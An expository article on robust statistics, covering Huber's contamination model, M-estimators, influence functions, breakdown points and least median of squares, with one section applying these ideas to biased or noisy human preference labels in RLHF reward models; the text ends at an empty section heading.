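# Robustness to corrupted data and its limits when the model of human judgment is wrong

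## Corrupted data and wrong models

Robust statistics is the study of how to draw sound conclusions when some of the data are wrong. The statistician Peter Huber laid its mathematical foundations in 1964. Engineers now apply the same idea to AI systems that learn from human judgments, because some of those judgments are careless or hostile. These methods can handle errors in a limited fraction of the data, but they fail when most of the data carry the same error, or when the data measure something other than what the analyst wants to know.

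Ten weighings of one object show the difference between corrupted data and a wrong model. Suppose the object weighs 50 grams and a good scale gives 49.7, 49.8, 49.9, 49.9, 50.0, 50.0, 50.1, 50.1, 50.2 and 50.3 grams. The mean is 50.0, and so is the median, the midpoint of the two middle values. Now suppose someone copying the readings misplaces two decimal points, turning 49.8 into 498 and one 50.1 into 501. The mean jumps to 139.9 grams, while the median moves only to 50.05. The median would stay there even if the two bad entries were a thousand times larger, because only their rank affects it. Suppose instead that the copying is perfect but the scale adds 3 grams every time. The mean and the median both rise to 53.0, and the readings agree with each other as well as they did before, so nothing in them looks wrong.

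The mean and the median are both estimators, which are rules for guessing an unknown quantity from data. The quantity we want to know is the target, in this case the object's weight. The data may measure something other than the target. For example, readings from the faulty scale precisely measure the weight plus 3 grams.

An estimator can miss its target through bias or variance. Bias is the gap between the target and the estimator's average over many repetitions of the whole exercise. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The squared bias plus the variance equals the average squared error. Macmillan's textbook page *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate* gives the matching equation for a single reading: measured value = true value + bias + random error.

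More data reduce only the variance. Averaging n independent readings divides the variance by n and the standard deviation by the square root of n. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.18 grams for single readings, 0.06 for the mean of ten and 0.006 for the mean of a thousand, but on the faulty scale all of these averages centre on 53. Youden (1984) wrote in *Experimentation and Measurement*, a primer for the US National Bureau of Standards, that "errors in the instruments are not revealed by repeated measurements." His first remedy was to have a competent laboratory check the instrument, which adds information that the readings lack.

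Whether such an error does harm depends on what is being estimated. Youden also pointed out that if the same scale weighs two objects, the 3 grams cancel when we calculate how much heavier one is than the other.

### When a fraction of the data is bad

Huber described data with a few bad entries as a mixture of two distributions. Statisticians call this the contamination model:

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

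G is the distribution that the analyst assumes for good data; for the scale, it is a bell curve centred on the true weight. H is the distribution of the bad data, F is the distribution of the data that the analyst receives, and ε (epsilon) is the fraction of bad data. Each observation is in effect bad with probability ε, and its value is then drawn from H if it is bad and from G if it is good. The analyst sees the value but not whether it is bad. In the copying example, two readings in ten are bad, so ε is about 0.2.

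The formula places no condition on H. The bad values may be widely scattered, all equal to the same wrong number, or chosen by an adversary who has studied the estimator and picks the values that increase its error most. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) lists causes ranging from mistakes in compiling the data to deliberate poisoning. Diakonikolas and Kane explain in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* that theorists plan for the worst case because a method that works against an adversary's choice of H also works for any other H, as long as ε is small enough.

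The model therefore covers a systematic error that affects few enough observations. Suppose someone takes some of the ten readings on the faulty scale, starting with the lowest, where errors shift the median most, and takes the rest on the good scale.

| Readings with 3 grams added | Mean (grams) | Median (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Lowest one | 50.3 | 50.05 |
| Lowest four | 51.2 | 50.25 |
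| Lowest six | 51.8 | 52.75 |
| All ten | 53.0 | 53.0 |

The error is 3 grams throughout. JCGM, the international committee that standardises the vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably when a measurement is repeated. This definition covers the form of the error but not how many readings have it, which heavily affects how well the median performs. Once half the readings are bad, no estimator can reliably identify which group is correct.

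Total variation distance, which makes "how much of the data" precise, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Rearranging the contamination formula gives F − G = ε(H − G), so contamination changes the probability of any event by at most ε, whatever H is. A scale that adds 3 grams to everything changes some probabilities by far more. A reading above 51.5 grams is almost impossible under G and almost certain on the faulty scale, so the distance is close to 1.

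Some error remains even when the model's assumptions hold. *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025), a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, proves that if the good data follow a bell curve and the corrupted fraction ε is small, then with enough data the median is within about 2.5ε standard deviations of the true centre. At 4 percent contamination, that is a tenth of a standard deviation. No estimator can do very much better. A result in the notes implies that, at 4 percent contamination, no amount of data can reliably separate a bell curve from a copy shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation, because an adversary can make the two look identical.

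### When the model is wrong for the data as a whole

Structural misspecification is an error in the assumed link between the target and the data, and it affects the data as a whole. An analyst who trusts the faulty scale assumes that each reading equals the true weight plus noise that averages zero, when the scale also adds 3 grams. The econometrician Armstrong (2025) divides a statistical model into an account of how the data at hand arose and a theory of how some aspect of the world works, and counts the model as misspecified if either is inaccurate. An analyst can get the first part right, correctly describing the readings as a bell curve around 53 grams, and still wrongly conclude that the true weight is 53 grams.

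A shared error is one that pushes most or all of the data in the same direction. The added 3 grams are a shared error, and they cause structural misspecification when the analyst does not know about them. But either problem can occur without the other. An analyst who learns of the 3 grams and subtracts them has a correct model of data that still contain a shared error. Conversely, a scale with a worn spring might give readings that are too high for light objects and too low for heavy ones. These errors have no common direction, but the assumed link is wrong for every object on the bench.

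When some of the data are corrupted, the pattern in the good majority still reflects the quantity we want, so a robust estimator works by finding that pattern. When the model is structurally misspecified, the majority's pattern no longer reflects that quantity. The median of the ten faulty readings accurately locates the centre of the majority, but that centre differs from the true value. Another robust estimator would find nearly the same centre.

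The categories overlap. A shared error confined to a small fraction of the data is contamination, as in the second row of the table, and a robust estimator limits the damage. A very slight error in every observation can also leave the data's distribution within a small total variation distance of the assumed model, in which case the effect is slight too. This helps explain why *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* lists "model misspecification" among the ordinary causes of contamination, since the phrase there covers models that are nearly right. A model that is badly wrong about most of the data needs a different treatment, and the University of Washington notes list errors "in the modeling of the problem itself" separately from corruption of the training data.

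### Human judgments as measurements

Companies that build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, use human raters to measure the quality of the models' answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the three stages of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model on a curated set of prompts and good answers. Next, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Many of these marks, called preference labels, are used to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score. In the last stage, the language model writes answers that no rater has read, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying far from where it started.

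Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The log-odds of preferring answer A equal A's score minus the other answer's score. If the scores are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. If A leads by 1 point, they choose it about 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, about 95 percent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training as a search for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. But a taste for one kind of answer over another does not cancel, because it changes the difference.

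A reward model is meant to measure how accurate and useful an answer is, but its data are raters' clicks. Training assumes that raters choose by quality and make fewer mistakes as the gap in quality widens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward model a proxy rather than "an absolute measurement device". The assumption can fail even when raters' errors have no common direction. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different feature catches their eye in each comparison, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce.

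Occasional mis-clicks affect a reward model differently from a consistent preference for confident prose. Suppose answer A is correct and cautious, answer B is wrong and self-assured, and A is better by 1 point. Careful raters choose A 73 percent of the time. If 5 percent of the labels are mis-clicks that record the opposite choice, A's share falls to about 71 percent and its fitted lead shrinks from 1 point to 0.89. If a hostile group supplies that 5 percent and always votes for B, the lead is still 0.82. The reward model ranks the two answers correctly in both cases. But if every rater unwittingly gives B 2 extra points for its tone, A's share drops to 27 percent, and the fitted scores put B ahead by a full point. Collecting ten times as many labels would make the estimate of B's lead more precise but would not correct the ranking.

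Even a little contamination can reverse a close result. When 5 percent of the labels are bad, A's share can move by up to 5 percentage points. If careful raters chose A 52 percent of the time, the hostile group would bring A's share down to just over 49 percent.

Raters do respond to tone in this way. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared the errors that crowdworkers found in model answers with those that experts found. The crowdworkers missed factual errors generally, and missed more in assertive answers. When the model was instructed to sound less sure, the crowdworkers reported a higher rate of factual errors than in ordinary answers, while the experts found a lower one. The experts' rate may have fallen partly because the instruction made refusals much more common, and refusals contain few facts to get wrong. That would not explain why the crowdworkers' rate rose.

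Random and systematic rater errors also call for different spending. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) calculates how much to pay for each reward annotation when annotations are noisy. If some noise remains at any price, the best plan is to buy many of the cheapest annotations. This result holds only for errors that average zero, and the paper adds that averaging doesn't remove a systematic bias in the reward. A developer with careless raters should therefore hire more of them, but hiring more won't correct the ratings if all the raters are swayed by confident prose.

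An error that only some raters share falls between these cases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They write the observed share of preferences as (1 − f)p₀ + f·p_shift, where f is the fraction of labels made under stress, p₀ is the ordinary preference and p_shift the altered one. This has the same form as the contamination formula. In one of their illustrations, stress shifts the preference by 15 percentage points in a fifth of the labels, which moves the overall preference from 50 to 53 percent and the fitted scores by about 0.12. Averaging more labels does not remove the shift, but f limits its size. Training the language model against the scores can then magnify it, especially when the penalty for straying from the original model is weak. The effect is a hypothesis and the numbers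 are illustrative; Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured it in real labels.

Developers may be unable to tell from the labels which of these problems they have. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) says that research on RLHF often treats raters' biases as flaws in data quality that better auditing will fix. The paper examines whether such a bias can be detected from behaviour at all. In the setting it studies, a biased person in one environment behaves exactly like an unbiased person in another environment with rescaled rewards.

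## Huber's problem of a sample with a few bad readings

In 1960 the statistician John Tukey showed that about two stray readings in a thousand can reverse the textbook ranking of two measures of spread, the mean deviation and the standard deviation. The mean deviation is the average distance of the readings from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance. The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington had recommended the mean deviation in 1914. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected in 1920 that, for readings that follow a bell curve, the mean deviation is only 88 percent as efficient as the standard deviation, so it needs about 14 percent more readings to reach the same precision.

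Tukey mixed two bell curves with the same centre, one three times as wide as the other, and asked what happens to Fisher's 88 percent as the share of wide readings grows. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, recounts that Tukey set this as a puzzle and told readers to think carefully before turning two pages to the answer. The mean deviation soon becomes more efficient than the standard deviation. Tukey put the crossover at 1.8 percent of wide readings, but Huber later corrected this to 0.18 percent.

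A few bad readings matter this much because the precision of a standard deviation depends on the fourth power of the errors. The fourth power of an error from the wide curve is, on average, 81 times that of an ordinary error, so two such readings in a thousand raise the overall average by 16 percent. At 5 percent contamination, the mean deviation is about twice as efficient as the standard deviation.

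The mean is affected less, but it still loses efficiency. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, puts its efficiency at about 70 percent, roughly the same as the median's, when a tenth of the readings in Tukey's mixture come from the wide curve. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. Dropping 6 percent at each end keeps its efficiency above about 95 percent as long as no more than a tenth of the readings come from the wide curve.

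An analyst would probably not notice anything wrong with such data, because about two thirds of the readings from the wide curve fall among the good ones, within three ordinary standard deviations of the centre. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, quotes Tukey's warning that the practical danger comes from "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", since analysts will catch gross non-normality.

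Real data often contain more bad readings than Tukey's example needs. Hampel collected estimates from several fields, including 8 to 12 percent gross errors in a spot check of a clinic's medical records, and 5 percent certain plus 2 percent suspected errors in seismogram readings. He concluded that 5 to 10 percent wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception."

Deleting the outliers and averaging the rest requires a reliable centre from which to judge which readings are outliers. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) adds that several outliers can mask one another, so that a test rejects none of them. Hampel reports simulations in which formal rejection rules worked about as well as the best robust estimators when the errors lay far from the good data. The rules did considerably worse when the distribution's tails were only slightly heavier than a bell curve's, because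 good and bad readings are then hard to tell apart.

### Choosing a penalty

Huber's 1964 solution limits how much any reading can affect the estimate, instead of requiring a decision to keep or reject it. In *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures* (2009), Huber recalls that he kept the usual criterion, an estimator's variance in large samples, and used the contamination model to describe small departures from the bell curve. He then looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance under that model.

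He searched among M-estimators. An M-estimator is the value T that minimises a sum of penalties on the distances between the data and the guess:

Σ ρ(xᵢ − T)

The function ρ (rho) sets the penalty for each distance. The centre with the smallest total penalty is the mean if the penalty is the squared distance, and the median if it is the absolute distance. The family also contains every maximum likelihood estimator of a centre. These estimators give the centre that makes the observed data most probable under an assumed distribution, and their penalty is minus the logarithm of the assumed density.

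The slope of the penalty, written ψ (psi), measures how strongly a reading pulls on the estimate. At the minimum the pulls balance, so the ψ(xᵢ − T) add up to zero. Under the squared penalty the pull grows in proportion to distance, so one misplaced decimal point can move the mean a long way. Under the absolute penalty every reading pulls equally hard. This protects the median from distant errors but discards information about how far away the good readings are. With clean bell-curve data, the median's variance is 57 percent larger than the mean's.

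Huber's penalty combines the two:

ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ k

ρ(t) = k|t| − k²/2 if |t| > k

Distances are measured in standard deviations of the good data. The penalty is quadratic up to a distance of k, as for the mean, and linear beyond it, as for the median, with the two pieces meeting at the same height and slope. A reading's pull on the estimate therefore grows in proportion to its distance up to k, then stays constant. A very large k gives the mean, and the estimate approaches the median as k shrinks towards zero.

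### The minimax argument

To choose k, Huber needed a formula for the variance. In a large sample of n readings from a symmetric distribution, the variance of an M-estimator is V/n, where

V = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²

E is an average over the distribution of the data, and ψ′ is the slope of ψ. For the mean, ψ(t) = t, so V is the average squared reading. A fraction ε of bad readings can make V arbitrarily large if they are far enough from zero.

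Huber's penalty limits how large V can be. A bad reading adds at most k² to the average in the numerator. The denominator depends on the share of readings within k of the centre, and the good readings alone keep that share above a minimum. V is largest when every bad reading lies more than k from the centre.

Huber then treated the problem as a game. The statistician picks ψ, an opponent picks the contaminating distribution H, and V is what the statistician pays. In this first version H must be symmetric about the true centre. The opponent's best choice gives the data the density

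f₀(x) = (1 − ε) · e^(−ρ(x)) / √(2π)

with Huber's own ρ in the exponent. This is the least favourable distribution. It has the shape of a bell curve within k of the centre and exponential tails outside. Huber wrote in 1964 that he had expected much heavier tails.

Huber's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for f₀, so no other M-estimator has a smaller V when the data follow f₀. All the bad readings in f₀ lie at least k from the centre, where a reading's influence on Huber's estimator is already at its ceiling, so no other symmetric H can raise the estimator's V further. Any other M-estimator therefore has a V under f₀ at least as large as the largest V of Huber's estimator, so its worst case cannot be better. Game theorists call the pair of Huber's estimator and f₀ a saddle point, because neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

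The value of k follows from the requirement that f₀ be a probability distribution, with a total area of 1. Write φ for the height of the standard bell curve and Φ for the area under it to the left of a point. The middle part of f₀ has area (1 − ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k)), and each exponential tail has area (1 − ε)φ(k)/k. Setting the sum equal to 1 and rearranging gives

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

The more contamination the analyst allows for, the smaller k must be. The table gives solutions for three values of ε, with V scaled to equal 1 for the mean of clean data.

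| Bad fraction ε | k | Huber's V, clean data | Huber's V, worst case | Median's V, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 1.94 |

An analyst who allows for 5 percent contamination accepts about 5 percent more variance if the data turn out to be clean. In return, symmetric contamination up to that level can raise the variance by at most 26 percent, whereas it can raise the variance of the mean without limit.

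### A sample of ten

Hampel reanalysed a famous small sample from a 1905 trial of two sleeping drugs. For each of ten patients it records how many more hours of extra sleep one drug gave than the other. From largest to smallest, the differences are:

4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.0

William Gosset, who published as "Student", used these data in 1908 to illustrate his t-test, and many textbooks then copied them as an example of data that follow a bell curve. The mean is 1.58 and the median 1.30.

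Huber's estimate needs a measure of spread that the 4.6 reading cannot inflate. The distances from the median are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 1.1, 1.3 and 3.3, and their median is 0.4. In a bell curve, half the readings lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the centre, so 0.4 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.59. If the analyst allows for one bad reading in ten, k is 1.14, and a reading's pull stops growing at a distance of 1.14 × 0.59, or about 0.68 hours.

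Start from the median. Readings between 0.62 and 1.98 lie within the limit, and there are seven of them, with a sum of 8.8. The 0.0 lies below the range and pulls down with the maximum force of 0.68. The 2.4 and the 4.6 lie above it, and each pulls up with the same force. The pulls balance when

(8.8 − 7T) + 0.68 + 0.68 − 0.68 = 0

so T = 9.48/7, or 1.35. Around 1.35 the limits are 0.67 and 2.03, which still enclose the same seven readings, so the calculation is finished. If the limits had crossed a reading, the analyst would have repeated the step with the new grouping.

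Suppose a clerk had typed 46 instead of 4.6. The mean would jump to 5.72 hours, but Huber's estimate would stay at 1.35, because the reading already had the most influence the method allows at 4.6 and the measure of spread would not change.

Hampel tried ten other robust estimators on the same data, including a Huber-type one with a slightly larger k, which gave 1.38. All ten estimates fell between 1.24 and 1.40, well below the mean. Robust methods can also give narrower confidence intervals. The 95 percent interval for the mean ran from 0.70 to 2.46 hours. The approximate interval based on a trimmed mean that dropped two readings at each end ran from 0.87 to 1.79 hours, about half the length.

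### When the errors lean one way

In the game above, the bad readings had to fall evenly on both sides of the truth, which real mistakes seldom do. Huber later called this assumption of exact symmetry "repugnant" and explained why he had made it. One-sided contamination causes a bias that stays the same size as the sample grows, while random error shrinks. In a large enough sample only the bias matters, so without the symmetry assumption the median would always be the best choice under the theory, even though it is wasteful at the sample sizes and contamination rates that most analysts face.

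The median's worst bias is easy to derive. Suppose the good readings follow a standard bell curve centred on 0. A bad reading shifts the median only by being on one side of it, so the most harmful arrangement puts all the bad readings far to the right. The median b is then the point with half of all the data to its left, and all of that half is good:

(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2

b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

Φ⁻¹ turns an area back into a position on the bell curve.

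| Bad fraction ε | Median's worst bias (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 50% | No limit |

For small ε, the bias is about 1.25ε. The limit of 2.5ε in the University of Washington notes is twice as large because it also covers an adversary who chooses which good readings to overwrite.

The sample size n does not appear in the formula. With 10 percent of the readings far to the right, the median's random error has a standard deviation of about 0.28 for 25 readings, 0.14 for 100 and 0.014 for 10,000. The bias is 0.14 in every case, which is half the random error for 25 readings and ten times the random error for 10,000.

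Huber proved that no translation-equivariant estimator has a smaller worst bias than the median. (Translation equivariance means that adding a constant to every observation adds the same constant to the estimate.) This is because good readings with different centres can produce the same distribution once bad readings are added. For example, if the good readings are centred on 0, adding 10 percent of bad readings on the right can make the combined distribution symmetric about 0.14. The *Short course on robust statistics* uses this distribution in its proof. By symmetry, good readings centred on 0.28 with bad ones on the left can produce the same combined distribution. Any estimator gives the same answer in both cases, so it misses one of the two centres by at least 0.14. The bad readings would not be apparent from a histogram, which would show a single symmetric hump.

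Huber's estimator has a slightly larger worst bias, about 0.17 at 10 percent contamination with k = 1.14. Ignoring this bias makes confidence intervals misleading. In *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) simulated ten thousand samples for each of several sizes and contamination rates, with every bad reading 4 standard deviations above the centre. They computed the usual 95 percent interval around a Huber estimate with k = 1.345 and counted how often it contained the true value.

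| Readings in sample | 5% bad | 10% bad | 20% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 91% | 82% |
| 50 | 92% | 84% | 45% |
| 100 | 88% | 67% | 8% |
| 200 | 82% | 39% | 0% |

Larger samples make the interval narrower without moving its centre closer to the truth. At 10 percent contamination, the interval's average length fell from 1.05 standard deviations with 20 readings to 0.35 with 200.

To keep its stated coverage, a confidence interval must be wide enough to allow for the worst bias. Fraiman and colleagues calculated the shortest such intervals. For 95 percent coverage at 10 percent contamination, the margin on each side is 0.62 standard deviations with 20 readings and 0.24 with 500, and it can never fall below 0.14, however many readings there are. The mean of 500 readings known to be clean has a margin of 0.09. The best k also shrinks as the sample grows, from 0.79 to 0.34, which moves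 the estimator towards the median, as Huber's remark about large samples would suggest.

The method turned out to depend little on the symmetry assumption. In 1968 Huber solved a version of the problem for samples of any fixed size, with contamination on either side. The estimator with the best guarantee against missing the true value by more than a chosen distance was again an M-estimator whose pull rises to a limit and stays there.

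### The influence of one reading

Frank Hampel, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, introduced a simpler way to compare estimators in 1968. His influence function measures how fast an estimate changes when a tiny fraction t of the data moves to a single point x:

IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

T(F) is the estimate for data with distribution F, and Δₓ is the distribution with all its probability at x. Tukey later proposed a version for actual samples, which adds one reading to the data and multiplies the change in the estimate by the new sample size. Adding an eleventh patient with a difference of 20 hours to the sleep data raises the mean from 1.58 to 3.25 but leaves the median at 1.30. Eleven times the change in the mean is 18.42, exactly the distance from the old mean to the new reading.

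The mean's influence function is x minus the mean, so it has no upper limit. For a standard bell curve, the median's is +1.25 for any x above the centre and −1.25 for any x below. An M-estimator's influence function has the same shape as ψ, so an analyst can tell from the penalty how an outlier will affect the estimate. The influence function of Huber's estimator levels off at about 1.53 when k = 1.14. Hampel also proposed letting the influence fall smoothly back to zero at large distances, so that a wildly wrong reading has no effect. One such estimator gave 1.29 for the sleep data.

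According to Loh's *Robust statistics* (2023), the worst bias for small ε is roughly ε times the largest influence. For the median at 10 percent contamination, this gives 0.125, close to the exact 0.14. At 40 percent it gives 0.50, about half the true figure, because the approximation gets worse as ε nears the median's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Huber cautioned in 2009 that the influence function strictly describes only the limit as contamination approaches zero, and that bounding it does not by itself make an estimator robust.

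### What counts as the centre

All of these results measure error from the centre of the good data. Huber pointed out in 1964 that contamination leaves this centre partly undefined, as with the hump that could have come from a true value of 0 or 0.28. He offered three ways to define the target. The first is to allow only symmetric distributions and estimate the centre of symmetry. The second is to use whatever value the estimator approaches as the sample grows. The third is to choose a feature of the data's distribution in advance, such as its mean or median. He found all three unsatisfactory and usually chose the one that made the mathematics easiest.

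Under each definition, the distribution of the data determines the target. On the faulty scale, all three definitions give a target of 53 grams, so an estimate of 53 grams has no error under any of them, even though the object weighs 50 grams.

Hampel defended this way of choosing a target. He argued that analysts often want "some value in the bulk of the data", and that a robust estimator gives the right answer if the model is true and changes little if the model is slightly wrong. But he said the method does not apply when an analyst wants the average income from a survey, because the very large incomes are real and the analyst must count them in full. An analyst cannot tell from the ten numbers in the sleep data whether the 4.6 hours is a recording error. If it is, 1.35 is the better estimate, but if one patient really did respond that strongly, limiting the reading's influence understates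 the average benefit.

Hampel treated systematic errors as a separate problem from gross errors. He pointed to randomisation and careful experimental design as ways to control systematic errors, both of which an investigator has to arrange before collecting the data.

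## Breakdown points and the regression line of a star cluster

Huber's penalty limits what each bad reading can do, but enough bad readings together can still carry the estimate anywhere. The breakdown point measures how large a fraction that takes. Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 doctoral thesis and published it in 1971, for whole distributions instead of samples. David Donoho and Huber gave a simpler version for finite samples in 1983. Take a sample X of n readings, replace any m of them with any values at all, and call the result X′. The breakdown point of an estimator T is

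ε* = the smallest m/n for which |T(X′) − T(X)| has no upper limit

Rousseeuw (1984) points out in *Least Median of Squares Regression* that this definition contains no probability distributions. It depends only on the sample and on how an adversary could corrupt it.

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) uses five measurements of a length: 6.25, 6.27, 6.28, 6.31 and 6.34. In the paper's example, a misplaced decimal point turns 6.31 into 63.1. The table adds the same error for 6.34 and then for 6.28, and includes a trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest readings.

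| Slipped decimal points | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29 | 6.29 | 6.28 |
| One | 17.65 | 6.30 | 6.28 |
| Two | 29.06 | 25.22 | 6.28 |
| Three | 40.36 | 44.06 | 62.80 |

The trimmed mean drops only one high reading, so a second one enters the average. The median fails once three of the five readings are bad. The breakdown points are therefore 1/5 for the mean, 2/5 for this trimmed mean and 3/5 for the median.

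In large samples, the breakdown point approaches zero for the mean, 10 percent for a trimmed mean that drops 10 percent of the data at each end, and 50 percent for the median. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that an M-estimator also reaches 50 percent if a reading's pull on the estimate rises to a limit and stays there as the reading moves farther away. Some texts, including Loh's slides, define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of bad data that an estimator tolerates, which is 2/5 for the median of five readings.

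An estimate can be badly wrong long before it breaks down, as the median's worst bias at 40 percent contamination showed.

### Why one half is the limit

The median of n readings breaks down when (n + 1)/2 of them are bad, rounded down to a whole number. This exceeds half only when n is odd, and no translation-equivariant estimator does better. In symbols, translation equivariance means that, for every constant a,

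T(x₁ + a, …, xₙ + a) = T(x₁, …, xₙ) + a

If someone measures from a different zero mark on the ruler, the estimate moves by the same amount as the readings. The mean, the median and trimmed means all have this property.

*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) illustrates the limit with a sample whose second half is a shifted copy of the first. With a shift of 100, the readings are 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 101.3, 101.5 and 101.8. The true value is near 1.5 if the first three readings are genuine and near 101.5 if the last three are. The two groups have the same size and spacing, so nothing in the data shows which is genuine. A rule of always choosing the lower group would give an estimate 100 too low whenever the upper group was genuine.

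The proof in *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) covers any sample, whether or not one half copies the other. Take a good sample X with an even number of readings.

1. Add λ to half of the readings and call the new sample Y.
2. Subtract λ from every reading in Y and call the result Z. The half that moved in the first step is now back in its original place, and the other half is λ too low.
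3. Y and Z each keep half of the original readings, so an adversary who can replace half of X can produce either of them.
4. Equivariance requires T(Y) − T(Z) = λ. The distances of T(Y) and T(Z) from T(X) therefore add up to at least λ, and one of them is at least λ/2.

The adversary can make λ as large as they like, so the estimator breaks down. If the number of readings n is odd, the same argument works when the adversary shifts (n + 1)/2 of them.

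The limit does not apply without equivariance. A rule that gives 6.3 as the length whatever the readings never breaks down. Davies and Gather also mention a more useful exception, in which an analyst who already knows the range of possible values confines the estimate to it, raising the breakdown point to 1. If the length must lie between 6 and 7, the estimate cannot be off by more than 1, though bad readings can still move it anywhere inside that range.

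### Fitting a line

A regression line y = a + bx describes how one quantity changes with another. A point's residual is its vertical distance from the line. Least squares chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, and a single bad point can tilt that line by any amount.

For a single quantity, moving from the mean's squared penalty to the median's absolute one raises the breakdown point from zero to one half. In regression the same change leaves the breakdown point at zero. At the best line, an M-estimator satisfies

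Σ ψ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ) · xᵢ = 0

so a point's pull on the slope is ψ multiplied by x. Huber's penalty limits ψ, but x can be as large as an adversary wants. Statisticians call this effect of an extreme x leverage.

Rousseeuw showed the consequence with simulated data. He placed 30 good points close to the line y = 2 + x and added a cluster of 20 bad points far to the right and below it. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47. Huber's M-estimator and two refinements designed to limit leverage gave almost exactly the same line. Rousseeuw's own method gave a slope of 0.97, close to the true slope of 1. The method still worked when he used 26 good points and 24 bad ones.

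Earlier statisticians had replaced the square in "sum of squares" with something gentler. Rousseeuw kept the square and replaced the sum with a median, following a suggestion that Hampel made in 1975. Least median of squares chooses the line that minimises

median of (yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)²

Geometrically, this means finding the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers just over half the points, and drawing the line along its middle. Points outside the strip can be any distance away without affecting its width. For a single quantity, the strip becomes an interval. In the example of five lengths with one misplaced decimal point, the shortest interval containing three readings runs from 6.25 to 6.28, so the estimate is its midpoint, 6.265.

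Least median of squares gives up precision in exchange for this resistance. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for least squares. Rousseeuw recommended using the method to find outliers and then running least squares with those points removed or given less weight. He also cautioned that a high breakdown point does not by itself make a method good.

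### Forty-seven stars

Peter Rousseeuw and Annick Leroy's 1987 book *Robust Regression and Outlier Detection* made a standard example of a data set on 47 stars in the cluster CYG OB1, in the direction of the constellation Cygnus. The data set lists each star's surface temperature and light output as base-10 logarithms. According to R Documentation's *Hertzsprung-Russell Diagram Data of Star Cluster CYG OB1*, 43 of the stars belong to the main sequence, the band in which hotter stars are brighter. The other four, numbered 11, 20, 30 and 34, are giants. Their surface temperature is about 3,100 kelvin, compared with 26,000 for the median star in the cluster, but they are among the brightest stars in the data.

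The first three slopes below come from *Example 12.1 Robust Regression and Leverage Points* in a SAS software manual, which reprints the data. The last comes from a least-squares fit to the 43 main-sequence stars in the same data.

| Fit | Slope | Light output when temperature doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all 47 stars | −0.41 | Falls by a quarter |
| Least median of squares, all 47 stars | 3.97 | Rises 16-fold |
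| Least squares without the six stars farthest from the least-median line | 3.05 | Rises 8-fold |
| Least squares, 43 main-sequence stars | 2.05 | Rises 4-fold |

Four stars out of 47, or 8.5 percent, are enough to reverse the sign of the least-squares slope. In the other three fits, brightness rises with temperature, but at different rates. Most main-sequence stars in the cluster have similar temperatures, so the few cooler ones strongly affect the slope. The main example is star 7, which Rousseeuw and Hubert class as intermediate between the two groups. Dropping it from the other 43 stars raises the least-squares slope from 2.05 to 2.80.

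*LMS and LTS with Substantial Leverage Points* (SAS Institute, 1999) computes the least median of squares line for the 47 stars. The program draws a line through each of the 1,081 possible pairs of stars, skipping 45 pairs that do not determine a usable line. For each remaining line, it ranks the 47 squared residuals and records the 25th smallest. The line with the lowest recorded value passes through stars 2 and 29 and has a slope of (5.74 − 4.39)/(4.56 − 4.22), or 3.97. The program then moves this line down by 0.26, to the middle of a strip 0.52 units high. The estimate has a breakdown point of 48.9 percent, because an adversary would have to replace 23 of the 47 stars to break it.

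### How outliers hide one another

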